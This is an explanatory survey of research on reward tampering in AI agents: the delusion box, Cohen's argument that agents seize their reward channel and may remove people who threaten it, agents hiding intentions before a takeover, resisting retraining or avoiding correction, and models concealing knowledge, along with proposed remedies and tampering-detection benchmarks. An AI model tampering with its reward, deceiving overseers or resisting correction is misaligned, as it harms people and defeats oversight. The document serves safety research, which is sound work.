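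How badly that goes for people depends on how much power the agent has. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent could make itself safe "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating". An agent that people can easily switch off may do best by staying useful to them, and it would look like a success to observers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers a very capable agent that controls its own reward. Such an agent would want a permanent supply of electricity and spare parts, and might try to take over much of the economy to secure it. People who could turn it off would be a risk to it, which might give it a reason to "disempower or eliminate us". This follows from the survival result only if removing people is safer for the agent than living alongside them, and Ring and Orseau's mathematics does not settle whether it is.

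Making the agent keep its original goal doesn't stop it from using the box. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that discovers a command for changing its utility function to a constant 1. After that, it only has to stop people from changing it back. The paper proves that an agent won't make such a change if it foresees the effects and judges the future by its current utility function. But the reward-seeking agent's current utility function is "the reward I receive", and a reward from the box counts as much as any other. The agent can therefore use the box without changing its goal, and in the survival result it guards its original code.

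### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and offer few proofs. Hibbard, who agreed with them, said the arguments were not complete proofs. The algebra behind 1/(2 − r) is simple enough to check by hand. The survival result is less well supported, because the formal argument covers only an agent that already knows exactly how its world works, has two possible programs, and still receives information about its true reward. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way, but they don't show it.

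Nobody can build these agents, but Hibbard points out that nothing in the arguments is specific to AIXI, and that ρ can be any way of assigning probabilities to histories. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small computable versions that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent that plans six steps ahead searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a tile that sets all of the agent's future rewards to the maximum. Once that tile is within six steps, the agent stops searching and goes straight to it, and afterwards it has no reason to prefer any action to another. Others have since given trained agents a similar opportunity.

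A bigger assumption is that the agent finds the box. Ring and Orseau suppose that it has explored enough to make P as high as their argument requires, but AIXI might not explore that much. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI doesn't explore enough and never loses the bias of its prior. Aslanides reproduced an extreme case in which the agent begins with a strong belief that the squares around it are traps. It loses 1 point per step by waiting and would lose 5 per step forever in a trap, so it stays in its corner until the simulation ends and never learns that there were no traps. With the wrong prior, an agent could leave a delusion box untouched in the same way, though a designer could hardly rely on that.

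Ring and Orseau also assume that using the box doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and that the inner environment has no access to the box's program. If running the box instead reduces reward by c per step, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − r − c). With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will still use the box by the time P reaches about 0.71. For an agent that expects 0.9, the threshold is 1, so the argument no longer shows that it will ever switch. A chance of being caught has much the same effect as the penalty, but it also gives the agent a reason to hide what it is doing.

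Finally, the delusion box shows only what would earn the most, and leaves open whether training would produce an agent that wants it.

### Why curiosity resists the box, and whom it protects

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimize ρ(h), the total prior probability of all the worlds that still fit its history. Suppose it starts with 16 equally likely worlds, eight of which contain a box. If it only looks at images it has programmed itself, the most it can learn is that the box exists, so eight worlds remain and ρ(h) stays at 1/2. If it leaves the box alone and observes the inner environment, it may be able to narrow those eight worlds down to one, which lowers ρ(h) to 1/16. The agent may try the box, but it has no reason to keep using it. It has a reason to survive, since a damaged agent learns less, but staying intact isn't enough to achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau concluded that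 this kind of agent may be the best suited to general intelligence in the real world.

Their version has a weakness in noisy worlds. A string of coin flips also rules out candidate worlds at every step, but teaches the agent nothing useful. Aslanides found that agents of this kind got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a successor that does not count noise as information. This agent kept exploring normally in Aslanides' mazes.

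Neither version's goal includes people's welfare. The agent would soon have little left to learn from a resident who sleeps through the night and takes the same pills every morning. It could learn more by waking the resident at three in the morning, or by withholding the pills to see what happens. It might keep the resident alive for further study. By the definitions used for the care robot, those are intrusive goals, and this agent would pursue them while perceiving the resident accurately. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents it as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher. It takes no reward from people, so they couldn't discourage it with a low score.

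## The number on the box: an agent that cannot tell a signal from what it reports

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent counted the reward it received, so it was sure to use the delusion box once it believed the box existed. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that first has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. They argue that it can never tell the message (the reward) from the referent (whatever the designer meant the reward to report), and that this gives it a reason to take control of how the message is sent.

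### Two explanations that fit every reading

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly states how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Michael Cohen explains this set-up in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Any real report of how the world is going might be flawed, but the box is accurate by assumption, so if the agent still goes wrong, a better measure of welfare would not have helped.

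Nobody can give the agent a program for the real world, so it has to learn how its actions lead to reward. After a while, it can explain its past rewards with either the "distal" hypothesis, that reward equals the number the box displays, or the "proximal" hypothesis, that reward equals the number the camera records.

On an ordinary day, the number on the box and the number the camera records are the same. If the box displays 0.7, both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.7, so more days like this can't favor either one. The agent can test them only when the two numbers differ, which it can easily arrange. While the box displays 0.6, it holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. It receives a reward of 1, but the distal hypothesis predicted 0.6. No similar experiment can count against the proximal hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera.

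Here is the same update with invented numbers. The agent starts out 99% confident in the distal hypothesis and gives the proximal one 1%. It also allows a 0.1% chance that a misread digit produces the result the other hypothesis predicts. Ordinary readings leave the odds at 99 to 1. After the card,

P(proximal | reward of 1) = (0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

A second card raises this to about 0.9999. One experiment was enough to overturn the agent's strong initial belief in the meaning its designer intended.

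### What the argument assumes

Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview. The first four lead to tampering, and the last two turn tampering into a danger to people.

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to guess quickly what scores points.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it tests rival hypotheses when a test is cheap. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't do this, but he expects normal progress in the field to produce agents that do.
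3. Before any test, the agent does not consider the proximal hypothesis vastly less plausible than the distal one.
4. Experiments cost the agent little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some course of action would let it take over the world, and it can find one.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about plausibility. Suppose ordinary work keeps the box at 0.6, a card would bring 1, and the time spent on the test loses the agent 5 points. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis probability p and has N steps left, the test is worth running when p × 0.4 × N is more than 5. If p is 1%, N must be more than 1,250 steps, which is less than a day at one step per minute. If p is one in a billion, N must be more than 12.5 billion steps, or nearly 24,000 years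 at the same rate.

Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for some agents. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer on which someone could alter the result. A program that can only move chess pieces would also struggle to devise an experiment. But an agent that does varied work in the world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to what it already believes.

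Critics mostly dispute the assumptions about how the agent thinks. Some deny that the intended hypothesis has so little advantage. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training need not produce an agent that seeks reward, though a later note limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world.

### From a card to a fortress

An agent that has settled on the proximal hypothesis can put a 1 in front of its lens, but it also needs the 1 to stay there. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list the threats as "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans". Suppose the agent expects a million years of full reward, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it. Cutting that risk to one in ten million gains it 0.9 years of full reward on average. Using energy does not reduce its reward, so the agent has a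 reason to put more energy into defences however safe the camera already is. People need some of the same energy to grow food.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* applies this to an agent rewarded for smiles on camera. Once it has glued a photograph over the lens, it might eliminate any real person who could peel it off.

Under the distal hypothesis, the agent would have had a reason to look after people, since the number on the box falls when they suffer. Cohen thinks it might still seek power to make sure that things went well. If the reward came from a person's report of their own satisfaction, seeking power might not increase it, because the person might object to a takeover. After the test with the card, the agent is just as thorough, but it protects the camera lens. It has no reason to look after people, and those who could reach the camera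 are a risk to it.

One of the interviewers objected that hacking a few lines of its own code would be much easier for the agent than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people would notice the hack and shut the agent down, so it would keep getting reward only if it also controlled those people. For the same reason, he doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over, since they would do better to behave well.

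This reply makes the simple experiment less plausible, because a robot that holds a card in front of its own camera is also likely to alarm people. It would have to run the test unobserved or do without it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that doesn't need the test. If it understands how its own training works, it can infer that each past success came with a high value in some memory location, and that controlling that location would be enough. The paper compares it to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once it is a full-grown grizzly, realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. Such an agent would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for a takeover. It would need detailed knowledge of computing, and it would still have to prefer the memory location to the task as the explanation of its rewards.

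*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a result about tampering much like Africa and Ting's, and adds that an optimal agent will cause a catastrophe if that is the only way to reach a high-value resource. But the theorem builds such a resource into its setup. Whether a secure camera in the real world requires harming people depends on Cohen's last two assumptions, which the theorem doesn't establish.

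Cohen doubts that other AIs could guard against such an agent, because guards trained in the same way would also intervene in their own rewards if they could. The stronger agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He also considers a guard whose reward rises when the other agent's falls, but calls that arrangement very unstable because either could gain an advantage at any time.

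### Five remedies

Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches to avoiding the problem and their concerns about each. Each approach breaks or weakens at least one assumption.

A myopic agent counts only the rewards it will receive within a short period. If that period is an hour, an experiment would use too much of it to be worthwhile, and a takeover would take too long. Cohen worries about how far designers can safely extend the period, since an agent might break the clock that ends it. He has proposed sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and counting only the rewards it gets before the operator leaves. The agent can learn from all its earlier sessions without caring about later ones. It might still manipulate the operator for better scores, which is an intrusive goal, but it would have no reason to use the operator to affect the outside world.

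*MONA* (2025) makes myopia more useful by having an overseer add reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The agent still optimises only its immediate reward, so it gains nothing from the early steps of a scheme unless the overseer approves of them. In Camera Dropbox, one of the test environments, an agent can block a camera and then score twice, as *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains. The method trades multi-step hacks for single-step ones, which *MONA* considers easier to deal with. Using a card the agent already holds would be a single-step hack.

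Cohen prefers imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. Such a system has no reward to tamper with. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would obviously be a bad imitation. They also answer six counterarguments. One is that a planner could arise inside the predictor and seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. They reply with the reasoning from the chess example, this time in favour of safety. They say the planner's actions have only ever affected a computation, so a model that covers only the computation explains the planner's experience and is much simpler than one that includes effects on Earth.

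*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is less confident, because language models learn from a wide range of writers, including malicious ones, and many fast copies of a model working together could do more than any person can.

Quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor, lies between imitation and maximisation. The system imitates a person but picks only from the best-scoring fraction of what that person might do. This works if the imitation is exact. But suppose the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to a dangerous scheme that no person would try, because it can't rule the scheme out. Suppose also that the scheme scores higher than anything else. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth will pick the scheme once in 100,000 times, but one that draws from the top trillionth will pick it every time, because the scheme alone takes up that whole fraction.

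*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds the same weakness in the common practice of penalising an agent for straying from an imitation of a trusted person. It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives probability only to actions it is confident the person would take and otherwise asks for help. This changes the rule to "Don't do anything I might never do". An imitator this cautious may rule out almost every action and keep asking people for help.

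A risk-averse agent judges each plan by how badly it could plausibly turn out. The most recent design comes from Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected reward per step is at most

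1 − (L + 1)p

When the agent's estimate falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 999, this happens by the time p reaches 0.002. The mentor also takes over at random for practice. The chance that a practice spell begins at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The agent thereby learns to do about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

This design should prevent events like covering the lens for the first time. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each extra bit in K(E) doubles the required L. The guarantee weakens as the event recurs, so it would gradually disappear if a mentor often covered the lens to clean it.

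The agent is also impossible to compute exactly. It treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses no reward signal. The agent watches people act, infers what they are trying to achieve and pursues that goal. Cohen finds the same ambiguity here. The actions the agent sees may have been meant to do people good, or to get human-like actions recorded on its machine. If the agent believed the second reading, it would take over the machine to keep such recordings coming. He allows that an agent may find this reading easier to dismiss than the one about the camera.

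### Making the intended meaning win

A designer could instead try to give the agent such a strong prior in favour of the box that it never tests with the card. If simpler hypotheses get more weight, as they do in AIXI, 30 extra bits of complexity would make the proximal hypothesis about a billion times less likely than the distal one. At those odds, the earlier test would not be worth making for nearly 24,000 years.

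One of Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent some cards in training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the correction needs a physical signal too, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button". This hypothesis is slightly longer but fits the data equally well. Cohen thought enough such complications might make the agent ignore it, and wanted others to find out whether that is reasonable.

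In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about which generalisations are "natural", Cohen argued that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test several models of what leads to reward, or they would fail at certain tasks. That is convincing for unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that any of those models will include the camera. An agent can test whether coins or stars score points without ever considering the camera's role.

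The card test also can't rule out that an agent treats its reward as evidence about the box, not as the thing to collect. Such an agent would expect a reading of 1 when it held up the card, and would regard that reading as false. The result therefore fits this view as well as it fits the proximal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues are right that no observation can refute the idea that the designer only wanted the reward sent, but no observation can confirm it either. The answer depends on how the agent's program uses the number. A standard reinforcement learning agent, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, values a false 1 as much as a true one.

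Cohen answers that any agent that learns its goal as it goes along must treat some observation as information about that goal, and can interfere with that observation. This shows that the agent could tamper, but not that it would gain from tampering. For example, a nurse who uses a thermometer to check whether a patient has a fever gains nothing by cooling the thermometer.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to put an AI in the nurse's position. It defines the training measure on the state of the person receiving care, which removes the incentive to falsify a report or hide an observation. It also calculates how much report-based signal the measure can tolerate. The result holds in a small, finite model where the judgements about who needs what are already available. A language model would first have to recover these judgements from raw text, and it is not yet known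 whether large models represent them internally.

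## Rocks and diamonds: attempts to reward the state behind the sensor

The nurse leaves the thermometer alone because she wants a healthy patient, and a false reading would mislead her. Researchers have proposed several ways to build an AI that treats its sensors the same way. Everitt and colleagues work through some of these proposals in a small grid world, where an agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area but can also put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

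### Four fake diamonds

The agent moves one tile at a time and pushes any rock or diamond in its way. It sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. If the agent steps up and then right, it pushes the one nearby diamond into the goal area. It can then stand still and collect 1 point per step.

The grid also has a special tile. Each visit to it adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles the agent sees, like a picture taped to part of a lens, and the fake stays in view wherever the agent goes. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all, so the agent can see at most four diamonds. It can visit the special tile four times, then walk to a spot where all four tiles in view are in the goal area. There it earns 4 points per step while the real diamond stays where it started. Delivering the real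 diamond as well would add nothing, because every tile in view already shows a diamond.

Suppose the visits and the walk take 20 steps (an invented figure). Over a run of m steps, honest work earns m − 2 points and the pictures earn 4(m − 20). The pictures earn more when m is above 26. Over 100 steps, they earn 320 points, compared with 98 for honest work.

Putting pictures in front of the camera is input tampering, because it pushes θ, the link between the world and the observation, outside the range the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues define θ by the positions of the diamonds rather than the full state of the world. A camera with a picture in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, so under a full-state definition this most obvious kind of tampering would not count.

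### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

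In the grid world, two such paths matter:

action → state → observation → reward

action → θ → observation → reward

The designer wants the agent to use the first path, by moving a diamond. The second path makes input tampering a possible instrumental goal. Both paths reach the reward through the observation, so a reward computed from the latest observation alone is the same whichever path the agent used. An arrow marks only a possible influence, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one exists. In this case, the points per step show that the agent does have an incentive to tamper with its input.

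The diagram also shows why the care robot faced a partial deterrent when it needed its reward camera to get about. A shared camera adds a path from the observation to the agent's next action and on to later rewards, which a separate camera removes. The deterrent from a shared camera is only as strong as the agent's need to see. In a small grid where nothing moves by itself, an agent with four pictures on its lens could walk to the goal area from memory, but in a house full of people it would soon bump into someone.

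### Paying for the whole record

The agent's record of past actions includes its visits to the special tile. A history-based reward is computed from that whole record:

Rₜ = R(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy can reliably do the task. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each possible record, so the record is enough to check whether the agent has followed the policy. The reward function gives reward until the agent first deviates. In the grid, it would reward an agent only for stepping up, moving right and then stopping, so taping pictures to the lens would earn no reward.

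A designer who could write this reward function would already have the policy and could install it directly. For the care robot, the designer would have to work out what a good carer should do after every possible sequence of observations and actions. A useful reward function would instead reward a finished task and leave the agent to find a good way to finish it. In the grid, it could count visits to the special tile and subtract the fake diamonds. But the designer has to know what that tile does, and nobody can list every way a capable robot might fool a camera.

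The existence result also requires a policy that reliably does the task. In an unpredictable world, the agent usually cannot have such a policy unless its observations carry some information about how the task is going. The result also covers only tampering with the reward function's input. If the agent can replace the function itself, the original function no longer determines the reward.

Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, proposed in 2011, addresses that second danger. A standard reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward signal it will receive, so it favours any plan that forces the signal up. Dewey's agent predicts how its history will unfold and scores that history with its current utility function, so it has no reason to replace the function. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, notes that reinforcement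 learning agents work against one safeguard after another, and that this change of design removes the problem.

The change protects the function but not its input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also had a fixed utility function, and it used the delusion box because that function depended only on what the agent observed.

An agent that protects its reward function also protects any mistakes in it. In another version of the grid world, the reward function at first wrongly rewards collecting rocks, and a visit to a human user corrects it. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds are both rewarded, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if no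 correction were coming. It has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

### Treating feedback as evidence

Dewey did not expect designers to write down the right utility function. His value learner starts out with many candidate functions and uses what it observes to judge which one people had in mind. It scores a plan by the average over the candidates,

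value of a plan = expected value of Σᵤ P(u | history) · u(history)

where P(u | history) is the probability that u is the right function, given everything the agent will have observed by then. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this idea to an ordinary reward signal, which the agent uses to infer the true utility function.

Suppose the care robot gives a probability of 0.9 to "the designer wants the resident to be well" and 0.1 to "the designer wants smiles on camera". Good care is worth 0.6 under the first candidate and 0.3 under the second. The photograph over the lens is worth 0 and 1. The robot values good care at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57 and the photograph at 0.1, so it leaves the lens alone. It would switch only if the probability of the second candidate rose above about 0.46. (All these numbers are invented.)

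In Cohen's example, one experiment with a card was enough to change the agent's belief about its reward. The value learner can avoid this if it understands that a covered camera reports a smile whatever the designer wanted. Both candidates then predict the same reading, so the reading doesn't change their odds. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the agent's only instrumental goal for the user's feedback is to make it more informative about what the user wants, provided the feedback has no other effect on the world or on the reward and carries no information about how the world works.

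The designer has to supply the rule relating feedback to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the right utility function and so has no data from which to learn the rule. Designers often assume that people mostly act in ways that serve their goals, but feedback that the agent has interfered with may not fit that assumption. With a bad rule, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a good rule, it may interrogate people forcefully to learn what they want sooner.

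An alternative is to have the agent estimate what the user would have said if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the real user. It can make this estimate if it has learned how the user makes corrections, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

None of this stops an agent from changing the people whose values it is learning. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that correctly locates value in humans and then gives them a drug that makes them easier to satisfy. Hibbard admitted in 2012 that his own design had this fault.

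### Paying for what the agent believes

Hibbard's model-based utility functions score the agent's learned model of the world. Designers had long written utility functions for agents with pre-programmed models, but doing so for a learned model is harder because nobody knows in advance what it will contain. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, Rₜ = R(bₜ), and the agent uses its observations only to keep its beliefs accurate.

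An agent that has just taped four pictures to its lens still believes the real diamond is outside the goal area, so it gets no reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared this with his reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would stop him from caring about his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he judges that future to be bad.

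Hibbard conceded that the agent needs an accurate model, but said that an agent without one would have simpler problems. He gave the example that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

The AI's beliefs must be accurate, and the reward function must also interpret them correctly. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two models that encode the same belief differently. Suppose the care robot represents 90% confidence that the resident is well, and 10% that she is ill, as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still treats the first number as the probability that she is well, it now rewards the robot for believing that she is ill.

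An agent that foresees such a mismatch may resist retraining. Everitt and colleagues again propose having the agent plan as if its present model would stay in use, which removes its reason to resist. Someone must still match the reward function to the agent's beliefs after each update. If the match is poor, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states to which the function wrongly assigns high reward.

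The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations pushes it to represent a hidden fact only if that fact could affect a later observation. In the grid world, the agent's view clears when it tries to add a fifth picture, and what it sees then depends on where the real diamond is. But suppose a sedated resident and a contented one would always look and sound the same to the care robot. Its model could predict every sound and image perfectly without representing the difference, in which case a reward computed from its beliefs would be the same for both.

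### When some of the rewards are false

These repairs change what the agent does with its information. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask how well an agent can do when some of the information is wrong. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function C can change the reward differently in each state. One example is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. In that state, C turns every true reward into 1.

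"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew from the start which world it was in. Its "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for baking and for standing in the shower. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 and the shower 0. In another, the values are reversed, but the robot observes the same rewards. If it only bakes, it loses all the true reward it could have earned in the second world. If it splits its time equally, it loses half in each world, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

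To do better, the designer has to assume something about the errors. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe, such as the laboratory that built the robot, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They prove that even then, there are worlds where an agent has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 25 states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1. The result applies both to an agent that tries to collect rewards and to one that uses them only as evidence. Even without trying to exploit the error, the second agent settles in a corrupt state if the false reading there is the best evidence of a good state that it can get.

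This limits the comparison with the nurse. She doesn't want to cool the thermometer, but she will still treat the patient wrongly if it is faulty and she has no other way to check.

The agent needs to learn about states other than the one it is in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's value only while in the shower, where its sensor is broken. With "decoupled" feedback, it can learn about the shower from another room. If three rooms give values of 0, 0 and 1 for the shower, and at most one room gives false values, the true value must be 0. More generally, suppose at most q states give false reports. A value learner then eventually loses almost nothing per step if it can learn about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, so that true reports outnumber false ones.

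Stories meet this condition well, since a robot can hear or read about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful evaluations that people give when the robot is back in the laboratory also meet it well. Watching an expert act is less reliable, because the expert's actions mostly reveal the value of whatever the expert can easily reach.

This method works best against errors that depend on where the agent is. The fake diamonds in the 2021 grid are pictures on the agent's lens, so they move with it. Asking in more rooms would not help, although a technician in the laboratory could remove the pictures. The method also fails when the people answering share a mistake. If a hundred people see a film of the sedated resident and mistake her smile for happiness, their vote confirms the error.

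When an agent can't check its rewards against one another, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilization, which here means choosing at random among the states with high observed reward. They tested this in a grid with several good tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The quantilizing agents had about the same observed reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. The method relies on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones, so a care robot that knows two ways to help the resident and fifty ways to fake a smile would usually choose one of the fifty.

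### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the general difficulty of training an AI to pursue a goal about the world when training can only use what reaches the AI's inputs. In its example, someone wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate, a goal that is "environmental" because it concerns the plate. The person presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. The AI could also get the reward by making a fake apricot, taking over the button, or changing how button presses reach it.

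The article proposes a test for any solution. During training, limits on the AI's actions mean that it can get the reward only by producing a real apricot. The limits then loosen, and easier ways of getting the reward appear. To pass, the AI must use its new freedom to produce apricots more effectively. This requirement rules out the trivial solution of switching off the AI's learning once training ends. The test also must not include any sensor that stays reliable whatever the AI does, because the AI could then pass by pursuing that sensor's reading.

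One approach is to get the AI to identify the hidden cause of its observations and pursue that. The other is to train it not to tamper. The first few times its powers expanded, the trainers would use an extra signal to tell it "that was a fake way of getting reward". They would then switch off the signal and see whether the AI still avoided tampering. Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is easier to try but shallower, because the AI may learn only to avoid interfering with its own reward. He would be more hopeful that an AI of the first kind would keep producing apricots if a stranger started pressing the button. Researchers have since used trained agents to test some remedies for tampering.

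### The diamond in the vault

An AI that knows whether the apricot is real could tell us. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through cameras. A thief could take the diamond and leave the cameras showing a picture of it, so that the people watching see nothing wrong, though the AI may know what happened.

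Suppose the trainers ask "Is the diamond safe?" and reward correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two things the AI might learn. A "direct translator" reports what the AI itself believes, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the cameras. If the cameras are accurate in all 1,000 training cases, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward, but their answers will differ the first time a thief fools the cameras.

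In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove two results about this. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable. They call an agent robustly capable if, under every change in its circumstances, it acts optimally by the standard it was trained on.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator, because doing so earns the most reward. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, the agent may turn out either honest or a simulator. A training method that depends only on behaviour, and has no preference among agents that do equally well in training, cannot guarantee an honest agent.

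The second result rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it doesn't give a probability. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions more often than others that are equally successful, as when Brown and Young's maze agents preferred shape over colour, and such a tendency might favour honesty. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't consider the possibility that the AI's beliefs have no clear translation into human terms.

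*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use what a model already knows. Trainers label each example with the quality of its evaluator, from poor to good, and later ask the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the feedback does not determine what the model will take "ideal" to mean.

Some evidence suggests that models hold information they don't report. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The best way to get the fact out was to write the start of a revealing reply and let the model continue. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment that altered 19 models' answers while they were writing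 them. In every model, the words that followed became less predictable to the model itself, a sign that the change had registered. Almost none could say what had happened, and those that noticed something odd attributed it to a typo or a joke. But text can become less predictable to a model without the model believing that somebody has tampered with it, so these models may have had little knowledge to report.

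### Catching a tampered measurement

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) used the vault to test tampering detectors in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated thousands of short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then check the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one case of tampering, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector's code overwrites the other two readings.

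The detector starts as a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. It is given a set of simple programs in which the measurements are always right, and a larger set in which they are sometimes wrong, with no labels marking the errors. It then scores pairs of cases, one real and one fake, in which every measurement indicates a diamond. The result is the share of pairs in which it scores the real case higher, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

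One promising technique is to look for botched tampering. When two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise these inconsistent cases. They then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering leaves similar traces inside the model.

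| Data set | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs acting on a vault | Whether the diamond is there | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | What an auditor would find | The probe for botched tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
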